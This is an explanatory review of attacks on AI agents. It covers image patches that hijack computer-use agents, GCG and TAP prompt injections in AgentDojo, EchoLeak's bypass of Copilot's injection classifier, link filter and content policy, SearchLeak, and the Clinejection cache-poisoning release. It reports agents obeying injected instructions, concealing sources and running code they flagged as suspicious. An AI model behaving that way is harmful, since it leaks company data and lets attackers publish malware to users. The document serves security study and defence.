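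None of these attackers falsified what the defender saw. The simulation in *The MAL Simulator* (2026) can give the defender false positives and false negatives at a rate of 1%, but as noise rather than as an attack. When the authors combined this noise with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, every defender's score dropped significantly, though a defender trained with noise still did best. They suspect the attacker did well because it preferred routes through software vulnerabilities, which take less time and leave fewer observable traces.

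### How far companies use them

Rice and colleagues know of no defence agent in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies instead automate responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known pattern appears.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more realistic tests so far. The researchers trained agents in simulation, then had them defend 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff at work, against a two-hour automated attack. Earlier tests outside pure simulation had used networks of fewer than ten hosts. The agents could power off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets.

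The best learned agent stopped the attack with less total harm than a hand-written policy, which also blocked the attacker but shut down much of the network by reacting to every alert. Five people experienced in reading logs did better than all the agents, mainly because they were better at recognising false alerts. An attacker who can set off false alerts at will could therefore get the defence agent to take healthy machines offline.

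## Optimised images and text that trigger an agent's actions

Attackers could only push the network-defence agents towards a bad choice from a fixed list, such as isolating the wrong machine. A language-model agent writes its actions as text, so an attacker can try to dictate that text. The mathematics is much the same as for the fraud classifier, but the attacker optimises for a sequence of actions instead of one label.

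### Pictures that take over a computer

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, much as a person would. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether an altered picture on the screen, which they call a malicious image patch, could take over such an agent. The patch can be placed in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post, and the changes are meant to be too small for people to notice.

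The target agent runs the same loop as the purchasing agent, except that its context includes a screenshot at every step. A program called a screen parser first draws numbered boxes around the buttons, icons and text in the screenshot and describes them in words. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) then writes the next actions as a short program, which the agent's software runs.

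Let $s$ be the marked screenshot, $u$ all the text the model receives, and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the tokens of the program that the attacker wants the model to write. The attacker looks for the pixel changes $\delta$ that solve

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\,u,\,s+\delta\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes exactly that program. The changes must be zero outside the patch, since someone who posts a picture controls only that part of the screen. Pixel colour values run from 0 to 255, and the researchers let each value change by at most 25. On the wallpaper, they faded the changes out towards the corners, which lowered the average limit to about 3.

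The screen parser complicates the attack because it has no usable gradient. The researchers therefore kept the patch clear of the parser's boxes and checked regularly that their changes did not create new ones. They also had to allow for the agent shrinking the screenshot before passing it to the model. They adjusted the pixels step by step until every token of the target program had a probability above 99%. A high threshold matters because the probabilities multiply. If each token had a probability of exactly 99%, the model would produce a 52-token program in full only 59% of the time.

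The tests ran in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment with 154 tasks in ordinary Windows programs. The agent used the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open-weight model from Meta. There were two target programs, a 33-token one that filled up the computer's memory and a 52-token one that opened a pornographic website. The patch took up about a seventh of the screen.

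A patch made for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair. With new requests on the same screen, it worked 57% to 100% of the time when the model always chose its most probable next token. On a new screenshot it never worked. The researchers then optimised each patch on 12 requests and 12 screenshots, and these patches worked every time on 12 new requests and 12 new screenshots. When the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the rate was 75% to 90%. Switching to a different screen parser lowered the success rate to between 40% and 98%, even when the model always chose the most probable token.

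The researchers also tried the patches in the middle of a task. They asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on the social network Bluesky, waited for it to reach the site and inserted a patch into the screenshot. On new screenshots, the memory patch worked 67% of the time and the website patch 42%. This assumes that the attacker's post is at the top of the feed.

These figures count an attack as successful if the model wrote the target program exactly, even if no harm followed. *AgentHijack* (2026), a later study of patches on web pages, separately records whether the model produces the target text, whether the agent's software accepts the output as an action, and whether the intended damage occurs.

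After about 74,000 optimisation steps, Aichberger and colleagues had a single patch that worked more than 90% of the time on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision. It never worked on the fourth version, which has the same number of parameters as one of the three but was not trained to follow instructions.

### GCG and TAP in a simulated office

An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but has to change text by replacing whole tokens. Researchers have developed two main ways to search for effective text, both originally for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

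GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs white-box access. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens that look likely to make a chosen response more probable, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The resulting text usually looks like gibberish. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs only the target's responses. One language model writes several candidate attacks, a second scores the target's responses, and the first writes variations on the highest-scoring attacks.

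*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, June 2026) adapted both methods to indirect prompt injection. The study used AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent has working tools for email, files, banking, travel bookings and Slack. AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and places the attacker's text where outside content would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. It then checks the state of the simulated office to see whether the agent has, for example, transferred money.

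The researchers chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of the four areas, which gave 80 task pairs. They targeted two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and OpenAI's GPT-5. GCG placed 15 optimised tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. For TAP, GPT-5 wrote the attacks and the smaller GPT-5-mini scored them. The researchers ran each search four times and tested every resulting injection six times.

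| Attack, tuned to one task pair | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, no optimisation | 11.2% | 6.7% | no figure |
| GCG | 23.0% | 20.2% | under 1%, using text optimised on the open models |
| TAP | 44.6% | not tested | 4.5% |

The first row and the Gemma result for GCG come from *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026), which takes its GCG figures from Hofer's earlier master's thesis. Hofer and colleagues could not run TAP on Gemma because they found no way to serve the model with tool calls. They suspect that Gemma resisted GCG slightly better than Qwen partly because it was worse at using tools.

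An attacker rarely knows exactly what the user will ask, so the researchers also made universal injections, each optimised over 18 training pairs and meant to work with any task and any goal. These did as well as the tailored ones, with TAP reaching 45.2% on Qwen and 4.7% on GPT-5. On GPT-5, the universal version of TAP succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of task pairs, about twice as many as the tailored version. But it never worked on GPT-5 in the travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the training pairs.

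Different texts worked on different models. Qwen often followed a fake system message that claimed authority, while GPT-5 usually ignored such messages and continued the user's task. The injections that worked on GPT-5 looked like a normal part of the document or were presented as a step the user's task required. In one case, the injected text was disguised as payment details on a bill. GPT-5 flagged the account number as odd and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. The purchasing agent would face the same difficulty, because supplier invoices normally contain payment details.

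### Why exact arguments are harder than a fixed phrase

Jailbreaking studies often report success rates above 80%, far higher than any in the table, partly because jailbreaking has an easier target. GCG typically maximises the probability that a response begins with a phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, I can help". A model that starts this way tends to go on to comply, and many different continuations count as success.

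An injected tool call has to name the right function and fill in the right arguments. If the supplier wants the contract prices, it won't receive them if the agent emails them to an address with one wrong letter. If the attacker has raised the probability of each token to 95%, the agent produces a five-token phrase correctly 77% of the time, but a 40-token tool call only 13% of the time.

The search also gets less guidance. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly all random injection attempts fail, and that a pass-or-fail result does not show which failure came closest. TAP's scoring model gives partial credit for this reason, but it counted apparent willingness as success. Only 52% of the attacks on Qwen that it judged successful had worked.

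When Hofer and colleagues aimed GCG at the exact tool call on a smaller set of tasks, it succeeded about 5% of the time, compared with about 13% when they aimed at a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the attacker's goal. The injected instruction already contains the recipient's address, and the agent can already write a tool call, so the optimised tokens only have to get the agent to agree.

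Aichberger and colleagues concluded the opposite for images. They put the whole program into the patch because, in their experience, an agent that an image had only steered off course often failed to write a working malicious program. The results probably differ because the attacker could adjust three million colour values in the wallpaper patch, each in small steps, but only 30 tokens with GCG.

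### Does the attacker need the company's own model?

GCG and malicious image patches both require access to a model's parameters. Cylance's customers had a copy of its model, but companies that pay to use GPT-5 or Claude never receive the parameters, and neither do attackers. An attacker would have to optimise the input on an open-weight model and rely on it also working on the target. One could therefore object that these experiments show little about the agents most companies use.

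For attacks that dictate exact actions, the transfer results mostly support this objection. The image patch failed on a close relative of the models it was made for. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined more than 40 models and found it very hard to make one jailbreak image work across them. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 task pairs:

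| Model | Injections tuned to one task pair | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Transfer depended more on model family than on size. The attack was about half as effective on a Qwen model with nearly 60 times as many parameters, but had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini. However, all the injections were optimised on one small model, and Hofer and colleagues think that optimising on several models together might improve transfer. A better method can improve transfer for jailbreaks. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), existing transfer attacks all scored 0% on GPT-5, while the paper's best method scored 18.67%.

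Aichberger and colleagues reply that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This is a good argument about criminals who don't care whose computer they hit, but it doesn't apply to the supplier, which wants one particular company's contracts and needs the attack to work on that company's model.

The objection is weaker for companies that run open-weight models themselves. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which uses images to manipulate the choices of computer-use agents, predicts that developers will deploy open-weight models directly or fine-tune them. *MIRAGE* (2026), another study of image attacks, reports that its attack transfers poorly but justifies white-box tests on the grounds that users increasingly run open models locally. Neither paper gives figures for how many companies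 do. But a company that built its purchasing agent on a Qwen model would be in the upper half of the table, and fine-tuning the model might not move it out.

White-box access is also less useful for text attacks than the objection implies. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random token suggestions, the attack on Qwen did no worse, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% with the gradient. TAP beat GCG without access to any parameters. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections, allowing it up to 260 attempts on the target agent for each task pair. It succeeded in 58% of AgentDojo cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11% on GPT-5-nano, compared with 24%, 20% and 2% for the best hand-written templates.

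Anyone can buy access to these models, but it is harder to test attacks on a company's agent. TAP used the agent's full responses and tool calls after every attempt, and Chen and colleagues' method required at least knowing whether the injected action had happened. To get this feedback, the supplier would have to build its own copy of the purchasing agent on the same commercial model, guessing the instructions and tools. Attacks developed on a different model work inconsistently. Text that Chen and colleagues optimised on GPT-5-nano worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 56% of the time in one test, which had only eight task pairs, and 2% of the time in another.

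Optimised images transfer to other models much better when the attacker only wants to change how a model identifies their content. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) optimised pictures on a set of open image encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for a model, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The altered pictures made GPT-4o mistake one thing for another, such as a cat for a dog, in 65.8% of cases. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more elaborate version of this approach also changes how newer commercial models describe a picture. Such an attack cannot make an agent mail a contract to a chosen address, but a dishonest supplier could use it to make an agent choose the wrong product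 from a catalogue.

An attacker can also get instructions into a commercial model through an image without optimising the image against any model. Many products shrink large images before passing them to the model, and Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) exploited this step. The security firm made images that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once shrunk, and used them to extract users' data from Google's Gemini CLI and other products. The hidden instructions were in ordinary language, like those in the email used for EchoLeak.

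## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's data. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that an email from an outsider to a single employee could make Copilot send some of that data out of the company. The attack needed no optimised text or access to the model. Aim Labs named it EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

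Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's context. The model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, then writes an answer. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can add text to the mailbox it searches by sending the employee an email.

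Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' own account. The attack ran like this:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search returned part of the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and picked out the most sensitive information in its context.
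4. It wrote this information into the web address of an image and put the image in its answer.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. The request delivered the address, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server, which logged it.

"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email, though they did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume only that the victim occasionally uses Copilot for normal work.

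The attacker could steal only what was in Copilot's context at that moment: the chat so far, the passages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the company. An employee who asked about parental leave would mostly have exposed personnel documents. At least in the version Ravia describes, the attacker could not make Copilot retrieve a particular contract and had to wait for someone to ask about it.

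### Getting the email retrieved

The email was useless unless Copilot's search returned it. Ravia explains the problem by assuming that the search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, though he does not know whether Copilot's search works this way. If $e(q)$ is the embedding of the question and $e(c)$ that of a stored passage, the software returns the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

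$$\cos\big(e(q),e(c)\big)=\frac{e(q)\cdot e(c)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(c)\|}.$$

A short email has one embedding, so it matches only questions on one topic. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that the software would split into many passages. Each passage contained the same instructions under a heading on a different subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence. If each heading matched 2% of employees' questions, with no overlap, twenty headings would match 40%.

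Ravia also considered a subtler method, swapping some letters in a text for similar-looking characters. A language model can still read the altered text, but its embedding can change a great deal. In a test on one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between phrases about greeting cards and the philosophy of science. An attacker could use this to spread copies of one passage across many topics. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it kept to the headings. The headings worked for questions on various topics, which is evidence that the whole EchoLeak chain could work on a commercial product, but Ravia gives no success rate to show how often it would have.

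### Why three safeguards failed

Microsoft had put a classifier in front of the model to catch injected instructions, which the company calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing the email as if it were addressed to the employee, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. Office emails often tell people to collect information and put it somewhere, so little distinguished this one from ordinary mail.

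Like the altered malware in the Cylance case, the email had to get past a classifier and still work. Here, changing the wording was enough, because GPT-4 followed instructions that were nominally addressed to someone else.

Bypassing XPIA alone would not have given the attacker any data. Copilot could not send email, so Aim Labs had to get the data out through the answer on the employee's screen. It first tried a link whose address contained the data. Copilot's second safeguard, link redaction, removed links to outside websites from answers, but it detected only the common way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple notation Copilot uses to format its answers. A link written another way stayed in the answer, and an employee who clicked it would have sent the data to the attacker.

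Images have the same alternative notation, and a browser loads an image without waiting for a click. But image loading was subject to the third safeguard, the content security policy, which lists the domains from which the browser may load images on Copilot's page. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include several Microsoft services, some of which would fetch any web address they were given. Aim Labs first found a way to use SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found a way to use Teams that required no action from the victim. The browser requested the image through Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server.

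| Safeguard | What it was meant to stop | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| XPIA classifier | Injected instructions reaching the model | The email read like a request to a person |
| Link redaction | Links to outside sites in Copilot's answers | The filter missed an alternative notation |
| Content security policy | Images loading from unapproved domains | An approved Microsoft service passed requests on |

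Evading a classifier was one step in the attack, and the later steps exploited ordinary web-security bugs. Programmers can fix a filter that misses a notation or close a service that forwards requests to anyone, but they have no comparable fix for prompt injection itself.

The email also helped conceal the attack by telling its supposed recipient never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons. Copilot then left it out of the sources it cited. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

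### Disclosure, severity and fix

Microsoft made the first repairs in April 2025 and completed the fix in May, according to Reddy and Gujral. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Before the fix, Ravia writes, company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral add that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts.

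Microsoft and Aim Labs made the vulnerability public on 11 June 2025. In the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), Microsoft rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5, which is high. They agree that the attack was easy, worked remotely, needed no login and exposed confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted some tampering with data and treated the damage as reaching beyond the vulnerable component.

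Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Ravia says the company confirmed that no customers were affected. Three days after the disclosure, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation. Stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so Microsoft was well placed to look for it, but outsiders cannot check the result.

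Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The only known theft was Aim Labs' own demonstration, and similar demonstrations went back to 2023.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists more than a dozen such cases in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), including ones in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Copilot had all three. Removing them one at a time shows what each contributed and what would be lost without it.

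If Copilot had been unable to read private data, the email could still have made it produce a link, but the link would have leaked little beyond the employee's own questions, which can be confidential. However, Copilot's main purpose depends on reading company files.

The instructions would not have reached the model if Copilot had not read untrusted content. Microsoft could keep mail from outside senders away from Copilot, but then Copilot could not summarise a customer's emailed complaint. Outside text is also hard to keep separate. Once an employee saves a supplier's offer in a shared folder, that text is in an internal file, and the software has to keep a record of where it came from.

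Without a way to send data out, the model could have obeyed the whole email and leaked nothing. This element of the attack is usually the least disruptive to remove, because most users would hardly miss external images in their answers. Willison says vendors have fixed almost all such attacks promptly, usually by blocking the route data takes out. He also warns that the possible routes are almost limitless, since any tool that can make a web request can send data out.

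The purchasing agent from the opening example needs all three elements to do its job. Nobody can stop it from sending messages to the attacker, because the attacker is the person it is supposed to answer.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still give its user a false summary or copy the wrong bank details into a payment, and injected text can lead an agent with other tools to run an attacker's code.

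Ravia and Willison disagree about whether EchoLeak was a new kind of attack. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model draw on trusted data elsewhere in its context. He argues that a more specific name helps people build more specific defences, as happened with one type of memory error once programmers had a term for it. Willison (2025) replied that this was the basic flaw behind all prompt injection and did not need its own name. Willison seems right about the mechanism, and Ravia's own comparison with a program that misuses its privileges is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. Ravia's case for novelty is stronger when it concerns what the victim had to do. He writes that in earlier attacks, users had to point the chatbot at the malicious material themselves, or the attacker could take only very limited data.

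### SearchLeak: the same way out a year later

In June 2026 another security firm, Varonis, got data out of Copilot by a similar route. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes its attack on the search function of Copilot's enterprise version. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the victim to click a link. Microsoft rated the vulnerability (CVE-2026-42824) critical and has since fixed it.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so tools that block suspicious links let it through. It contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line, which can contain a login code, in the address of an image. Varonis says the attack could also have reached calendars, shared files and anything else the victim was allowed to see.

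To block images in Copilot's answers, Microsoft marked the finished answer as code, so that the browser would display any image instruction as text. But Copilot's page showed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the answer was complete. The content security policy then failed much as it had in EchoLeak, because it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's search-by-image feature fetched whatever address it received.

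Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had dealt with the route through Teams, but a year later another approved service could still pass requests to an attacker. Varonis recommends that companies check every approved domain for services that fetch addresses supplied by users.

Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required the employee to click a link, but it gave the attacker more control. The EchoLeak email worked only if the employee asked Copilot a suitable question, and it could leak only what was in the context, whereas the SearchLeak link contained the attacker's own question. Keeping outside email away from Copilot, one of the remedies above, would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the link put the attacker's text where the employee's own request normally goes. A company that applies Willison's test therefore has to count links as untrusted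 content too.

### How common injections are on the web

Researchers developed both attacks. To find out what other people are attempting, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It looked for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year, although three months is a short record.

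Most of what Google found was unsophisticated. Some website owners played pranks, such as making AI assistants change their tone. Others wanted to promote their business, add context to AI summaries or keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration techniques researchers published in 2025.

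Google's April 2026 post gives no total, but Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published one the same month in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using an older snapshot. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. More than half of the initial matches were false alarms, such as articles about prompt injection.

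Two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
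| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine targeted only the system prompt. The large numbers at the top come mainly from a few formulas that people copy, and the most common is a request for random numbers. Many site owners use injections defensively. Even Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article on malicious injections by telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.

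Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking them to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest when the software had reduced the page to plain text, at 3.9% overall and 8% for the small models. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments, and converting the page to plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. None of the models had tools to misuse, so the tests give little evidence of how often an agent would take a harmful action.

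The web counts are a poor guide for a company worried about its mail and files. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media. A website can also show an injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were disguised, worded in unfamiliar ways or not written in English.

The search method also helps explain why the results look so crude. Both scans began with lists of known phrases, most of which openly address an AI system or tell it to disregard its instructions. The EchoLeak email avoided such language to get past Microsoft's classifier. A phrase search would probably have missed the same text on a public website, and no scan of the public web could have found it in a private mailbox.

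## Clinejection: from a GitHub issue title to a compromised software release

EchoLeak could leak only what was already in Copilot's context. An attacker can do far more with an agent that can run commands. In January 2026, someone attacked an agent of this kind that Cline used to sort bug reports. Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installations. The attack led to an unauthorised release of the tool's command-line version, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers.

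### Build pipelines, secrets and caches

A build pipeline is a set of automatic jobs that test, package and publish a program. GitHub, the site where Cline keeps its code, calls these jobs workflows. They run on temporary machines, either at a set time of night or when a chosen event occurs, such as a new bug report (an "issue"). Workflows that publish software need secrets, mainly the keys that prove to a software registry that a new version comes from its real maker. Anyone who holds such a key can publish in the maker's name. Workflows also share a cache of downloaded components to avoid fetching them again each time. Khan (2026) points out in *Clinejection* that any workflow on GitHub can read from and write to this cache, even if its developers never set it up to do so. A job without secrets can therefore leave files there for a job that has them.

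### The route Khan found

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 whenever someone opened an issue, which anyone with a GitHub account could do. The model was supposed to analyse the issue and write a first reply. The workflow copied the issue's title directly into the prompt and gave the model tools to edit files, browse the web and run commands.

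Cline had taken some precautions. The agent could read the company's code but not change it, and the only secret within its direct reach was the key for using Anthropic's model. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found a way from there to the publishing keys:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles an error message and tells the agent to install a helper package. The package's address appears to belong to Cline but leads to the attacker's code. Installing the package runs that code before the model can inspect it.
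2. The code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and GitHub makes room by deleting the entries that have gone unused for longest, including Cline's genuine components.
3. The code stores altered components under the same names.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly release workflow loads the altered components, which run and send the publishing keys to the attacker.

The second step is necessary because nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry. That step had become much easier a month earlier, when GitHub started deleting excess entries immediately instead of every 24 hours. The third step requires the attacker to know which names the release workflow will look for. Each name combines the operating system with a fingerprint of the project's dependency list, according to the naming rule Willison (2026) quotes in *Clinejection*, his comment on Khan's post. Cline's code is public,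 so anyone could work out the names.

The stolen keys belonged to the workflow for nightly test versions. Cline's production releases needed a maintainer's approval and did not use the cache, but an attacker with the nightly keys could bypass that process and publish to every user. Those keys also worked for production because the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue keys per publisher rather than per extension, and because Cline used one package for both kinds of release on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages.

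Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of Cline's repository and with his own Anthropic key. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He inferred the other steps from Cline's configuration and his experience with Cacheract, a tool he had written to automate cache poisoning. In a later statement quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stressed that he had not tested the attack on Cline's own repository.

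He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up by email and messaged Cline's chief executive, but nobody at Cline replied. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

### What the unknown attacker did

By then someone had probably taken the keys. Khan had seen Cline's nightly workflows fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Cacheract. On 10 February he received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working keys for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. He passed this on, and the next day Cline told him that it had replaced every publishing key and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

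For npm, however, Cline had deleted the wrong key. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), staff had checked their work on a page that showed no active keys, but the page did not list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the attacker used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The security firm StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, but Cline took about eight hours to publish a clean version and revoke the key. According to The Hacker News (2026), StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft observed an increase in OpenClaw installations.

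### When the keys were stolen, and how serious it was

Michael Bargury investigated the case independently with the help of Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a public archive of GitHub activity to recover an issue that had since disappeared from the site. His account goes further than Cline's:

| Question | Cline's post-mortem | Bargury's investigation |
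|---|---|---|
| When did the attacker get the keys? | Gives no date | The evening of 27 January, US Eastern time |
| How? | Describes what "an attacker could" do | Through a planted issue title that followed Khan's method |
| Who was it? | "A third party" | Probably a bug hunter who had found Khan's tests |
| How serious was it? | Low impact on users | "As high as it gets" |

Bargury's date is when the attacker opened the issue, 03:51 UTC on 28 January. If the attack worked as Khan describes, the attacker could not have obtained Cline's keys until the nightly workflow next ran, at about 2 a.m. UTC on 29 January. The failures Khan noticed suggest that the attacker was still working on the cache some days later, so the theft probably took place between 29 January and 3 February.

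Either way, it happened before Khan published, so his blog post did not give the attacker the idea, but his tests may have. He ran them in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read the test issues from 2 January onwards. Bargury found that the attacker's title closely followed Khan's. He thinks the attacker meant to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the payload was harmless and partly because the same account had just probed a test repository another company set up for bug hunters. This is plausible, but Bargury could not recover the scripts the attacker ran.

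Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), calls the incident an "unauthorized npm publish", and Bargury objects to that description and to the low severity rating. Cline rated the harm to users, which was small as far as anyone knows, while Bargury rated the access the attacker had gained. Access is the more useful measure for a company deciding whether to run a similar agent. Nothing in Cline's pipeline made the payload harmless, and the attacker could have used the same key to send malware to the same people. If the anonymous email was truthful, the attacker had also held a key for the far more popular editor extension until Cline replaced it.

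### Would a more resistant model have been enough?

Only one link in the chain was a failure of the model:

| Link | Kind of failure | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude obeyed an issue title | Model | A model that treats titles only as data |
| Strangers could start an agent that runs commands | Configuration | An agent without command access |
| The release workflow loaded a cache that the triage workflow could alter | Pipeline design | No cache in release workflows |
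| Nightly keys could publish production versions | Key management | A separate publisher and package for nightly versions |
| Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days | Process | A monitored security inbox |
| Cline deleted the wrong npm key | Process | A check that the old key no longer works |

If Claude had ignored the title, this attack would have failed at the first step. But an attacker can keep opening issues with different wording, and each one adds to the chance of success. If the attempts were independent, a model that followed the instructions in only 1% of such titles would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 issues. Someone might notice 100 strange issues, but nobody stopped Cline's attacker from opening several more in the days after the first.

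Newer models do not reliably solve the problem either. In a test described in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, coding agents checking a software library for security flaws ran a malicious program that the researchers had hidden in it. The planted text, written for Claude Sonnet 4.6, also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026). In some runs, the newer models noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. The institute concludes that no model update can fix this. Results from four models cannot prove that, but they do show that a company cannot rely on an upgrade.

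Fixing the cache or the nightly keys would have protected production releases even if Claude had followed the instructions in every issue title. The attacker could still have run code on the triage machine and stolen the Anthropic key, so the agent's command access also mattered. Rizwan says that giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text amounts to giving every GitHub user command access. On that view, the company should have asked whether it would let any stranger run programs on that machine, whichever model it used.

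The harm also came at a stage that involved no model. Claude ran one installation command, and hours later an ordinary script in the nightly workflow loaded the altered files. Someone who reviewed only that workflow would have found no AI in it.

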